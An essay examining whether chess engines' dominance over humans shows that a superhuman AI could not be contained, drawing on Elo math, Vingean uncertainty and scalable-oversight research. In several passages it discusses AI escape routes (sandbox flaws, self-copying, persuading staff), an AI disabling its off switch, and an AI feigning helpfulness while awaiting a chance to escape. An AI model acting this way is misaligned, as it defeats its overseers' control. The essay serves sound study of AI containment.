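# Chess engines, skill gaps and the containment of superhuman AI

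## What is chess supposed to show about containing an AI?

AI containment means keeping an AI system inside a limited environment, with a limited set of actions and few channels to the outside world. The keeper is the people containing the AI, together with the tools they trust, and the contained system is the AI itself. Most of the dispute over containment concerns a contained system that is more capable than its keeper and may have reasons to get out. There is no long record of such contests, but there is a record of people playing chess against machines that outclass them, and those who doubt that anyone could contain a superhuman AI often cite it.

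Suppose a company has a model it does not trust. The model runs on computers with no internet connection. Staff type in questions and the model answers in text. It may also write programs and run them in a sandbox, a sealed-off software environment that the staff wipe after each session. A weaker, trusted program screens every answer before anyone reads it, and whoever is on shift may cut the power. The keeper here is the staff, the screening program and the sandbox together. Containment fails if the model finds a flaw in the sandbox and copies itself to an outside machine, persuades an employee to carry something outside, or gives an answer that does serious harm when someone acts on it.

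Older writing calls this kind of arrangement boxing. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) takes the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and defines it as physical or informational containment that limits a system's sensors and actuators, the parts through which it takes in information and acts. Bostrom classes boxing as a form of capability control, along with measures such as running the AI on inferior hardware or setting tripwires that shut it down automatically. His other family of methods, motivation selection, aims to give the AI goals that agree with human interests. People would box an AI because they can't be sure that motivation selection has worked.

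Alfonseca and colleagues also set a demanding standard for success. They count a superintelligent machine as containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise. Without the second condition, a strategy that never let the machine act would meet the standard.

### Chess engines

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. The most important ones here are Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero (Leela). Engines overtook people long ago. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat IBM's Deep Blue in 1996 and lost the rematch in 1997. He complains in Fortune (2018) that the rematch is the one everyone remembers. In 2003 he still tied matches against two programs running on commercial servers. By the time he wrote *The Chess Master and the Computer* for The New York Review of Books, a $50 program on a home PC would crush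 most grandmasters.

Elo ratings measure chess players' strength. The difference between two players' ratings, the skill gap, predicts how they will split the points when they play each other. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives Stockfish a rating of 3700, over 800 points above the human record of 2882, which in theory makes it a 100-to-1 favourite against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Other estimates are a little lower, such as the rating of about 3600 that ChessBase's *Kasparov on machine intelligence* gives for engines.

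An ordinary amateur has almost no chance against a top engine. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal, who is rated about 1100, calculates a 1 in 1.3 million chance against Stockfish 14. Titotal adds that the true chance is probably even lower, about equal to the odds of stumbling on a bug in the program.

A chess engine can beat people without playing perfectly. Kasparov said in Fortune that the machine only has to make fewer mistakes than its human opponent. People even judge some positions better than the engine does. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* includes one that a human can easily see is a draw, because White's extra pieces can accomplish nothing. Despite such blind spots, Stockfish would beat every living human over a normal match.

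### The argument and who makes it

Written out, the argument from chess to containment has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A much stronger player almost always wins.
2. The weaker player cannot foresee how.
3. Containing a superhuman AI is a contest with a much stronger player.
4. So the keeper should expect to lose, even without being able to name the way out.

Most of this appears in a transcript of Eliezer Yudkowsky's TED talk. Yudkowsky has worked since 2001 on what people now call AI alignment, the problem of shaping what a powerful AI prefers and does. He declines to predict how a conflict between humanity and a smarter AI would go, and says that he similarly can't predict how a member of his audience would lose to Stockfish. If he could predict Stockfish's moves, he could play that well himself. But he says, "I can predict who wins the game."

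Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, gives the same reasoning about Deep Blue. Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to guess its moves but kept a well-founded belief that it would try to win. Vingean uncertainty, a term that recalls the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, means being unsure of a more capable agent's actions while being fairly sure of their outcome. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) extends the point to IBM's Watson, which played the quiz show Jeopardy!, and to the game-playing program AlphaZero. It treats such unpredictability as an obstacle to controlling intelligent systems generally.

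In titotal's account, Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting an AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people at any intellectual task) to an amateur trying to beat a grandmaster. Miles saw no point in discussing the details of the fight, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". The gap between an amateur and a grandmaster is smaller than the gap between a human and Stockfish, but it is large enough to support his point. By the same rating arithmetic, titotal's chance against Carlsen is 1 in 24,000.

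In a debate, the chess comparison mostly serves to shift the burden of proof. Sceptics tend to ask exactly how the AI would escape, then propose a way to block each route someone suggests. But an amateur who studies the line that lost the last game learns only to avoid that line, and will lose the next game in some other way. If containment resembles chess, a long list of blocked escape routes is weak evidence that the AI will stay contained.

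People may also underrate how much a gap in skill matters. In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a parable about chess, a player reasons that a professional with perhaps three times his practice might be only 10% better than he is at forking two pieces with a knight. A young woman challenges this reasoning by asking whether he would like to bet money on the game.

Yudkowsky's talk and Miles's comparison both concern open conflict between humanity and an AI, so premise 3 is needed to apply the lesson to a keeper and a contained system. An article in Scientific American gives one reason to see containment as a contest. A machine with a fixed purpose cannot achieve it once it is dead, so even a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee has an incentive to disable its own off switch. The article warns that people could end up in "a kind of global chess match" against such machines. A keeper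 who could switch the machine off would then be its opponent, even if nobody had intended a contest.

The website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs as "a dicey affair". The phrase appears in *Resources for Chapter 6*, which accompanies the chapter "We'd Lose".

The contest can also take the form of advice. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes building two kinds of chess-advising oracles, which are AIs that can only send and receive messages. One kind tries to help the player win, while the other gives deceptively bad advice to make the player lose. The player does not know which kind is giving the advice. A bad oracle can use its superior skill only through advice the player chooses to believe. The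 player is therefore in much the same position as the staff in the example above, who read answers they could not have produced themselves.

### Two arguments that do not need chess

Yudkowsky and Soares rest their case against boxes mainly on the danger of using the AI's work at all, not on the skill gap. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the same website, they grant that a secure box is easy to build by burying the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them. But an AI in such a box is useless. Its builders want new technology from it, so somebody (they call her Alice) will have to carry out instructions that she does not fully understand, and the AI can then act on the world through her. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that a smart enough AI could manipulate even a paranoid gatekeeper, but their main argument would hold even if nobody could manipulate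 Alice.

Alfonseca and colleagues use computability theory to argue that no single algorithm can solve every case of the containment problem. For any program and input, one can build a larger program that runs the original and then, if it finishes, does something harmful. The larger program harms people exactly when the original halts, so a checker that could always tell harmful programs from harmless ones could also determine which programs halt. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can do that. A real checker can therefore at best have a small error rate that never reaches zero.

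The proof does not depend on the program's skill, since a short, simple program can defeat the perfect checker as well as a highly capable one can. The theorem also allows for a cautious keeper who blocks everything that nobody has managed to verify. Such a keeper does not meet the paper's definition of containment, because some harmless actions will never get through, but the problem is lost usefulness, which is also the problem Yudkowsky and Soares identify. Whether the chess comparison is sound does not settle whether either argument is correct.

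### The keeper controls the board

Critics of the comparison can accept premises 1 and 2 in full but dispute premise 3, the claim that containment is a contest with a much stronger player. In chess, the rules fix the starting position, give both sides equal forces, and require the players to continue until the game ends. A keeper, by contrast, chooses the starting position, decides which moves the contained system may make and what information it gets, and can stop play at any time without a reason. If a grandmaster had to start with a king and a few pawns, could move only the pawns, and lost whenever an amateur opponent chose to stop the game, the grandmaster would still be the better player, but that might not help much. On this view, premise 3 is false or at least incomplete, because no one can predict the outcome of a contest with a much stronger player without knowing what the contest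 is. It therefore doesn't follow that the keeper should expect to lose.

titotal puts a version of this to Miles directly: an amateur can beat Stockfish, given an extra queen. The claim rests on games at odds, a handicap in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, although reviewers of the essay's forum version, *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, later objected that a Leela built for such games is far better at them than Stockfish. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* draws a similar moral from AlphaZero, that "superintelligence is not omnipotence", and also leans on the missing queen.

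The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, raise a different objection. Chess pits an unaided human against a machine, whereas people facing a hostile AI would use every tool they had, including other AI systems. Barak and Edelman suggest that such tools could greatly extend the range of software that people can formally prove secure, and so prevent an attacker from getting in. Their objection concerns the size of the skill gap more than the game itself. If they are right, the people containing an AI would be more capable than the chess comparison assumes.

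Defenders of the chess argument can reply, as titotal partly anticipates, that the real world has secret information, far more possible strategies, and room for betrayal, all of which favour the more intelligent side. titotal's hope also depends on people discovering a rogue AI early, and one reader of the essay answered that detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence. The keeper's advantage depends on how well the keeper knows the limits of what the AI can do. Those limits are clear for Stockfish, which cannot make up for a missing queen by acting outside the game. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) points out that a top chess program may make moves no human could predict but will not generally do anything except play chess, and contrasts this with general AI, whose scope is much harder to bound.

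### What would test each premise

Premise 1, that the much stronger player almost always wins, is the easiest to check against data. Rated games show how often the weaker side scores at a given rating gap, and where ratings stop being a reliable guide. Handicap games show how large a head start offsets a gap in skill. Attacks on Go programs test the "almost always" part separately, by showing whether a weak player can beat a superhuman one without becoming good at the game.

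Premise 2 raises the question of how someone can be confident who will win without knowing what moves will be played. Arbital itself allows an exception for domains so simple and closed that people already know the best play, and a keeper would presumably like to build such a domain. Premise 3 raises two more questions: what changes when the keeper sets the rules, and whether the contained system has to act within them. The chess argument and its rival differ mainly on these two questions. Researchers can test the conclusion directly by setting weaker overseers against stronger systems and measuring how often the overseer wins as the gap grows.

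## How can you predict the winner but not the moves?

Vingean uncertainty is named after Vernor Vinge, who wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell sent a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think that a writer's extrapolation fails once a character is smarter than the writer. Arbital quotes Vinge's account but rejects the most pessimistic reading of it, that people can know nothing at all about a smarter mind.

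### Why Deep Blue's builders could not predict its moves

Yudkowsky's point about Stockfish also applies to Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict its move in every position could play as well as it does. IBM's programmers played worse than Deep Blue, so there must have been at least some moves they could not predict. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states the general rule that in a domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones.

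Deep Blue's programmers were confident that it would try to win because they knew it searched possible continuations and picked the move it scored as most likely to win. The stronger someone believes the program is, the more confident they are that it will win and the less sure they are which move it will play next.

The principle covers people working without machine aid. A reader of the entry objects that anyone could work through Deep Blue's program by hand and find its exact move, although it would take an absurdly long time. The people containing an AI could do this faster by running a second copy, which should produce the same output if given the same inputs and random numbers. But a chess player sees every engine move once it is played and still loses. Running the copy first helps if the harm shows up during the test run. If the copy produces a design that nobody understands, the staff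 still won't know what using it would lead to.

### A random player and a master

Arbital uses an imaginary player called RandomBlue to explain how someone can be unsure of every move but sure of the result. In each position, an observer writes down a probability for each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The observer needs no chess knowledge to be well-calibrated, meaning that moves given a 5% chance are played 5% of the time. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, for example, the observer can give each of them 5%. The observer then has the same expectations about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but would expect the two players to get very different results.

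Suppose a game comes down to five turns. On each turn the player has three sensible-looking moves, A, B and C, and only one of them keeps a winning position. The observer can't tell which one, and gives A a 50% chance of being the right move, B 30% and C 20%.

A master who always finds the right move will play A if A is right, B if B is right and C if C is right. So the observer's probabilities for the master's next move are also 50%, 30% and 20%. A random player draws its moves in the same proportions. Its chance of hitting on the right move is

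0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.38

on each turn, and 0.38 multiplied by itself five times is about 0.008. The random player therefore wins less than 1% of the time, while the master always wins.

The master's choice, unlike the random player's, depends on which move is right. The observer's percentages reflect the observer's ignorance of the position, which the master doesn't share. Arbital attributes this ignorance to the observer's lack of logical omniscience, the ability to work out everything that follows from what one already knows. A logically omniscient observer would give the right move 100%, and the random player would then play identically to the master.

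Yudkowsky used an earlier version of the example in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), with a system that draws its moves from his own guesses about Kasparov. He wrote that it would sometimes make dreadful moves that the real Kasparov would never make, such as opening by pushing the pawn in front of the king's knight two squares. Several readers pointed out that if Yudkowsky was certain Kasparov would never play the move, his system would give it a probability of zero and never play it either. They were right, but the argument doesn't need dreadful moves. Every move in the five-turn example looks reasonable, and the random player still loses. Another reader suggested a system that draws from Kasparov's own probabilities, and expected it to crush both Yudkowsky and the system built from Yudkowsky's guesses. The random player's results depend on how much the person supplying the probabilities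 knows.

The observer should also react to a surprising move in opposite ways, depending on which player made it. If the random player plays C, the chance that the position is still won falls from 38% to 20%. If the master plays C, then C was the right move and the observer's favourite, A, was a mistake. In a real game, an unexpected move by a strong opponent is usually bad news, because the opponent chose it over every move that looked better.

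That inference depends on a correct belief about who is moving. *The Least Expected* (2012) describes how a software bug led Deep Blue to make an unexpected move during its 1997 match against Kasparov. In effect, Deep Blue played like RandomBlue for one turn. Campbell, one of the machine's developers, said that Kasparov took the move for a sign of superior intelligence and never considered that it might be a bug. Someone who already believes that a contained system is brilliant could misread its errors in the same way.

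### Coins, pinballs and thermostats

Many processes have unpredictable steps but a predictable outcome, and most of them are not intelligent. A reader commenting on *SEQ RERUN Belief in Intelligence*, a 2012 repost of a Yudkowsky essay, points out that nobody can predict each toss of a fair coin, yet about half of a long run of tosses will be heads. A reader of the original essay makes the same point about a pinball, which bounces unpredictably but ends up in the hole at the bottom.

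Another reader points out that you can work out the result for a coin or a pinball from the probabilities of the individual steps. The five-turn example shows that those probabilities are not enough for Kasparov, because you have to know that he is trying to win.

A thermostat is a better comparison. If it is set to 20°C, the room will stay near 20°C, although nobody can say when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The thermostat's actions vary because it is correcting for these circumstances. The reader who raised this thought Yudkowsky was making a mystery of something every control system does. That seems right, and it makes the forecast about Deep Blue look more ordinary. It also makes the forecast look more conditional, since a thermostat can keep a room warm only if the house has a boiler.

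### What the forecast of a winner rests on

In the original essay, *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. The second prediction requires knowing that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough. In chess, predicting the winner depends on knowing the rules, the other side's goal, and its strength, as shown by its track record.

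The same ingredients appear in the measure of skill that Yudkowsky proposed in *Optimization* (2008). Take all the possible outcomes and find the share that are at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one that happened. The agent's power in bits is then

power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good).

An agent that hits a target met by only one in a thousand possible outcomes has exerted about 10 bits of optimization. If only one in a million would meet it, the figure is about 20 bits. The calculation requires a set of possible outcomes, an order of preference among them and an observed result, and chess has all three. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody can measure optimization exactly outside small, formal domains.

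Predicting an outcome from skill requires knowing the goal. A friend who secretly wanted Yudkowsky to miss his flight would use the same knowledge of the city to arrive late. In chess the players have opposite goals, so if Deep Blue achieves its goal, Kasparov loses. An AI with an unknown goal might be just as good at achieving it, but the keeper can't predict from that skill alone whether the AI will try to leave.

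Yudkowsky's partial answer is to infer the goal from some of the evidence and test the inference on the rest. Arbital adds that people can sometimes be more certain of an agent's methods than of its goals. Someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could tell that it was built to move electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, a keeper might expect an AI to resist being switched off, whatever its goal. This may well be true, but chess is not evidence for it, because Deep Blue's programmers chose its goal.

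Inferring the goal from behaviour also has a weakness. As a reader of *Optimization* noticed, any behaviour looks like success at something if there is no limit on the preferences one may assume. Yudkowsky replied that a claim about preferences is justified only if it makes predictions in advance. That test is hard to apply to a contained system. A year of polite, useful answers fits both an AI that wants to help and one that is waiting for a better chance, and the two explanations predict the same behaviour until the chance comes.

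A huge number of final positions count as a win for Kasparov, but anyone who knows the rules of chess can check whether a given position is one of them. Similarly, the passenger in the car knows that the airport exists and that roads lead to it. But the keeper of a sandboxed AI doesn't know whether the sandbox has a flaw, and if it has none, no amount of skill will find one.

Another reader of *Optimization* argued that chess is a poor guide to the arrival of superhuman AI, because chess has a fixed set of possible positions, while superhuman AI would change the concepts needed to describe the outcome. Yudkowsky answered that new knowledge mostly opens new paths to old goals. People who drill for geothermal energy to light their homes have the same goal as candle-makers did, but they use parts of nature that candle-makers had never heard of. If he is right, a keeper who doesn't know the rules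 will find the AI's moves harder to guess and gain no advantage over it. But the AI can still succeed only if a path to its goal exists. Arbital makes an exception for very simple, closed domains. Anyone can memorise perfect play at noughts and crosses, and then even the cleverest opponent can only draw.

**The track record.** When Deep Blue lost its 1996 match to Kasparov, its programmers knew its goal, the rules and its search method. They could predict from the design that it would try to win, but not that it would succeed.

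*Belief in Intelligence* makes a related point about people. Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. A weak player guessing either man's next move can only pick whatever looks best, so the guesses for both will be identical. Believing that Kasparov is better only raises the probability the weak player assigns to him winning. As one reader observed, Kasparov's record justifies that belief.

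If an AI has no record of escapes, the people containing it have to use its performance on related tasks, such as finding flaws in software or persuading people, to estimate its ability to escape. They also have to decide how well those tasks predict escaping. The lack of escapes is evidence too, but its strength depends on whether the AI was trying to escape and whether anyone would have noticed an escape.

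Because the goal, the rules and the record are all in doubt, only a conditional forecast is possible. If the system is trying to escape and has a way out available, it is more likely than the people containing it to find that way out. This is a good reason to worry, but the forecast is much weaker than the one that Stockfish will beat an amateur, which has no such conditions.

### How opaque are the moves?

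The Deep Blue argument rules out predicting every move a stronger player makes, but some of those moves can still be predicted. *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017), which describes a statistical model of how people choose chess moves, covers 26,450 positions from games between good amateurs, rated about 2050. The players chose the same move as the engine Stockfish 7 in 12,388 of those positions (47%), and one of its top three moves in 74%.

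The players were trying to find good moves, not to guess Stockfish's. But a weaker player would also guess by picking the move that looks best, so 47% is a fair first estimate of how often such a guess would be right. The figure may be too high for a game against Stockfish itself, which could steer towards positions that amateurs find harder.

Some moves are easy for anyone to predict. In one position from the same data, White had three ways to recapture a pawn, and 151 of the 155 recorded games that reached it continued with the capture that the engine rated best. Sequences of moves are harder to predict. If each guess had an independent 47% chance of being right, ten in a row would be right about once in 2,000 attempts. A single move that the weaker player didn't see can also decide a game. Similarly, a keeper who can predict nine in ten of a contained system's actions has learned a lot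 about it, but may still miss the one that matters.

Good average accuracy can also hide bad individual predictions. The newer version of the model in *Stopped Watches* fitted the overall totals five to ten times more closely than the old one. Yet in a position that had occurred in 911 games, it gave almost no chance to a move that 94 players had chosen. *Stopped Watches* compares this to timing 200 runners with broken stopwatches, each stuck at a different time. If the stuck times happen to have the same spread as the runners' times, the totals look excellent even though the individual readings are meaningless.

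People can often understand a strong move once they have seen it. A reader of *Expected Creative Surprises* reported that games between programs make sense to people, and that most new young grandmasters rely heavily on engines in training. A chess player can lose, study the game and come back stronger. The keeper of a superhuman AI can learn this way only if the first loss is survivable, or if people can examine an action before it takes effect.

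### Does "it will win somehow" help a keeper?

Knowing that Stockfish will win doesn't help an amateur choose an opening. Similarly, knowing that an AI will escape somehow doesn't help its keeper choose between a second screening program and a better sandbox when they can afford only one.

The forecast must also be specific enough to turn out false. Yudkowsky treats the belief that Kasparov is the better player as a prediction that could fail, since Mr. G might beat him. "It will get out somehow" can fail only if someone says what counts as getting out, and by when. Otherwise, however many years pass without an escape, someone can still say it will happen later.

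The AI researcher Richard Ngo has sketched how a weaker player might make better use of knowing that their opponent sees more. Minimax, the standard method in game-playing programs, looks ahead through the possible moves and assumes that each side will choose its best one. A player with enough computing power to search the whole game would need only minimax. Real players see only part of the game, but they can learn about the rest from a stronger opponent's choices. If the opponent seems to blunder, the player should suspect a tactic that they have missed.

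Ngo proposes valuing each position on the assumption that the opponent chose to go there. He compares this to a model of share dealing in which the dealer sets a selling price at what the share is worth *given that somebody wants to buy it*, since the buyer may know something the dealer doesn't. How suspicious to be depends on the opponent's alternatives. An opponent who gives up a queen with many good moves available is probably setting a trap, whereas the same sacrifice in a lost position is much weaker evidence of one. A keeper could treat the contained system's suggestions the same way. If the system recommends an odd design when several simpler ones would do, the keeper has reason to examine that design more closely.

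Ngo doesn't know how to calculate these values in general, because each one depends on estimates for the rest of the game. He thinks it is more promising to start with positions where the opponent's skill hardly matters. A player who sees a checkmate in one move should normally play it, because the opponent is far more likely to have made a mistake than to have a clever plan. The main danger is that the player has misread the board.

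Predicting the winner helps in choosing defences, even when the moves are unknown. Keeping a system off the network works equally well whether the system is weak or brilliant, provided the staff are right that no other connection exists. A screening program that must recognise dangerous answers becomes less reliable as the system producing them improves. Staff who expect the system to outplay them therefore have more reason to trust the missing connection than the screening program.

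Ngo also advises playing solidly when ahead, even if this gives up some of the lead, and seeking complications only when behind. A keeper starts ahead because the system is already inside, so the solid choice would be to accept a less useful system in return for defences that people can check completely. But being ahead is not enough on its own. Ngo recommends playing against a version of Leela that starts with missing pieces, and says it is frustrating to constantly feel that he should be winning without knowing how to use his advantage.

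Predicting the winner, even without the moves, can help you decide whether to play at all. In *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity*, an interview on Conversations with Tyler, Kasparov tells the economist Tyler Cowen that top players no longer take on the machines because "you know the outcome". A company can also decline to run a system that it expects to lose to. But Kasparov can say the outcome is known because no choice of opening would change it. The company would need to know that no choice of defences would change its own result, and for that it has to estimate how often a system of that strength would get past each defence.

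## What does an Elo gap tell you, and where does it stop?

In chess, a formula gives estimates like this. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Every extra 400 points in the Elo gap multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten.

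| Gap in points | Stronger player's expected score | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.760 | 0.240 (about 1 in 4) |
| 400 | 0.909 | 0.091 (1 in 11) |
| 800 | 0.990 | 0.0099 (1 in 101) |
| 1,200 | 0.999 | 0.0010 (1 in 1,001) |

FIDE, the international chess federation, uses a printed table instead of the formula. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* describes the formula as a close approximation to the table. In the current table (FIDE, 2023), the weaker player's expected score is 0.08 at a 400-point gap and rounds to zero beyond 735 points.

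### One in 1.3 million

titotal's 1 in 1.3 million chance against Stockfish 14 comes from this formula. Stockfish 14 has an estimated rating of 3549, which is 2,449 points above titotal's 1100, and 10^(2,449/400) is about 1.3 million. Strictly, the figure is an expected score, so it could mean one win in 1.3 million games, or two draws.

Nobody has measured titotal's figure, which comes from extending the formula's curve far beyond the gaps at which players usually meet. Playing 1.3 million games at ten minutes each, without a break, would take about 25 years. The blitz list of CCRL (2026), a group that rates engines by playing them against each other, contains about 2 million games in total, spread across 2,782 programs.

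Curves that agree at small gaps can disagree enormously at large ones. FIDE's table fits a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of about 286 points. At a 200-point gap, the bell curve and the formula both give the weaker player 24%. At 2,449 points, the formula gives 1 in 1.3 million, while the bell curve gives about 1 in 200 million billion. No feasible number of games would show which is closer to the truth, and the true chance may depend on something neither curve describes, such as the bug titotal imagined stumbling on.

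A losing streak doesn't show how large the gap is either. FIDE calls the rating gap implied by a perfect score "necessarily indeterminate" and lists it as a notional 800 points. At that gap, if there were no draws, the weaker player would lose 50 games in a row about 61% of the time, so 50 straight losses fit a gap of 800 points almost as well as one of 3,000.

### How results become ratings

For each game, FIDE subtracts the player's expected score from the actual score and multiplies the difference by a factor, which is 20 for most established players below 2400. If a player rated 1500 draws with one rated 1700, the lower-rated player gains 20 × (0.5 − 0.24), or about 5 points. CCRL instead uses a program to estimate the ratings that best fit all the results together.

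Both methods use only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. A rating therefore has meaning only within the pool of players whose games produced it. Lichess, an online chess site, notes that ratings in isolated populations can become inconsistent with ratings elsewhere, and gives the example of India, where many players are reportedly underrated.

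Games between badly mismatched players can distort ratings even within one pool. FIDE used to treat any gap above 400 points as exactly 400. *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025) explains that a top player therefore gained at least 0.8 points for every win, however weak the opponent. A player who wins nearly all such games can raise their rating without getting any better. FIDE now counts the full gap for players rated 2650 or more, who gain nothing by beating an opponent more than 735 points below them. It still applies the 400-point limit to everyone else.

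A rating also holds only for one time limit. ChessTV's *World ranking* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen's August 2026 ratings as 2823 in classical chess, 2803 in rapid and 2860 in blitz. The clock matters much more when a person plays an engine. Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, on an ordinary four-core processor, could match the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time, or about seven seconds against two hours. The estimate did not come from a match, but it shows that a skill gap means little unless we specify how long each side has to think.

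A program's rating also changes with the rules. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, reports that Stockfish 18 is rated 4093 in Fischer Random, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, and 3829 in Chess324, another shuffled variant. The two lists come from different sets of games and don't share a zero point, so Stockfish isn't necessarily 264 points better at Fischer Random.

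### Why engines and people are not on one scale

Carlsen leads the December 2026 list with 2804, his lowest rating since 2010, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Stockfish 17.1 topped CCRL's blitz list in May 2026 with 3792. The difference is 988 points, which gives Carlsen an expected score of about 1 point in 300 games.

But the 2804 rating comes from games between people, and the 3792 rating comes from games between programs. A post quoted in *SSDF Ratings are 100% accurate* (Silver, 2004) points out that Elo names the measuring system, not the measurement. The 800-point gap behind the 100-to-1 odds against Carlsen has the same problem.

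Computer-chess enthusiasts have tried to convert between the scales. One rule of thumb, from the forum discussion *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, is

FIDE rating = 0.70 × CCRL rating + 840.

*CCRL scaling versus human player* (Laskos, 2019) uses the same rule for games at tournament speed and adds 100 to 150 points for blitz, at which engines are especially strong against people. Without that addition, the rule puts Stockfish 17.1 at about 3494, which reduces the gap to Carlsen to 690 points and raises his expected score to about 1 in 54. The rule's proposer criticised another poster for extrapolating beyond the available data, and the same criticism applies to using the rule for the strongest engines.

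The conversion is doubtful even at levels where people can still test it. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, says that two engine rating lists agree at around 3500 but differ by perhaps 200 to 250 points for engines at the level of strong amateurs. He attributes this to the programs that calculate the ratings. Kaufman played a couple of fast games against an engine that CCRL rated 2535 and could not believe that it would earn the grandmaster title, which requires a rating of 2500. The rule of thumb would put that engine at about 2615.

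Stockfish would still beat Carlsen in a match, but these caveats weaken any argument that depends on the exact size of the gap.

### Draws and cycles

In November 2025, *AI Rating List* (Schröder, 2025) published the results of a 3,000-game match between Leela and Stockfish 17.1. Leela won 520 games, lost 354 and drew 2,126, for a score of 52.8%, which corresponds to a lead of about 19 Elo points. Without the draws, Leela won 59% of the games, which would correspond to about 67 points. Some enthusiasts prefer to rate engines this way, and *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* calls the method WILO, for wins and losses. The Elo formula ignores which engine has the white pieces, although White won 772 of the 874 decisive games in the match.

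A keeper would care how much of an expected score comes from draws. At a gap of 400 points, the weaker player's expected score of 9% could come from winning 9 games in 100 and losing the rest, or from drawing 18 and winning none. If the keeper only has to stop the system from getting out, a draw may be as good as a win, and the second player would then succeed twice as often as the first.

Ratings also can't represent a cycle. Suppose A scores 75% against B, B scores 75% against C, and C scores 75% against A. If A is rated above B and B above C, then A must be rated above C, which predicts the wrong winner when A plays C. If each pair plays the same number of games, all three players score 50% overall and get equal ratings. The formula then predicts a 50% score in every pairing, which is wrong by 25 percentage points each time.

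Something similar has happened in Go, where a program that loses to amateurs beat a superhuman one. In chess, a contributor to *A direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems* expected people's results against engines to differ from predictions because people can use strategies designed to beat computers, but couldn't say how large the effect was.

### Skill ceilings

In some games, extra ability eventually stops improving results. At noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players should have the same rating, however much they differ in other abilities.

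Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, describe this with one rating for general ability, g, and another for a particular game. Below some level g₁, a player cannot play the game at all and a little more ability makes no difference. Above a higher level g₂, the player has reached the skill ceiling. In between, the game rating rises in a straight line:

game rating = E₁ + α(g − g₁),

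where E₁ is the rating of someone who cannot play and α is how much each point of general ability adds. If α is 0.5, a 400-point lead in general ability becomes a 200-point lead in the game, and the weaker player's expected score rises from 9% to 24%. If both players are above g₂, the lead disappears.

Engels and colleagues tested the idea on a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who reaches 1, 6, 11 or 16 can reach the number five higher on their next turn, whatever the opponent does, and so can always win. Language models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs played each other. The programs' ratings were flat for the weakest models, rose with general ability, and levelled off once models had found the winning rule. Some of the weaker models fitted this pattern badly. Even a modest player can learn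 the rule and then beat a cleverer opponent who starts on the wrong number.

Nobody knows how strong a chess engine can get. On CCRL's blitz list, the top ten engines draw between 75% and 90% of their games, while engines rated around 2500 draw about a quarter. These games start from the normal position with a few standard opening moves. The draws suggest that the best engines may be close to unbeatable, as some readers of titotal's essay believe. But two engines can also draw because they overlook the same things, and engines are still improving. Stockfish's developers report that version 19 is up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18.

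A ceiling on chess skill narrows the gap between two players only when the weaker one can get close to it too. An amateur can't, so the ceiling doesn't help them against Stockfish, wherever it is.

### Does the world have a ceiling?

Readers of titotal's essay also argued over whether greater ability eventually stops helping in the real world. One reader expects any such limit to be far above human level, arguing that ability keeps helping for longer in chess than in noughts and crosses because chess has many more positions, and that the physical world has far more still. The reader compares people to a four-year-old playing a third game of chess who still forgets half the rules, and notes that people often see in hindsight that they acted badly.

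The same reader argues that small differences in ability can outweigh large differences in resources. The Chinese government had far more money than OpenAI but had not matched its language models. Someone fairly objected that China had not put all its money into trying, so the example doesn't show what a much bigger budget could have done. The argument from hindsight is stronger because an avoidable mistake is direct evidence that better play was possible, although some mistakes are visible only with information that nobody had at the time.

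Another reader thinks central banks and governments would be easy to bring down, and that they have survived because no nonhuman opponent has tried. This is hard to check without such an opponent.

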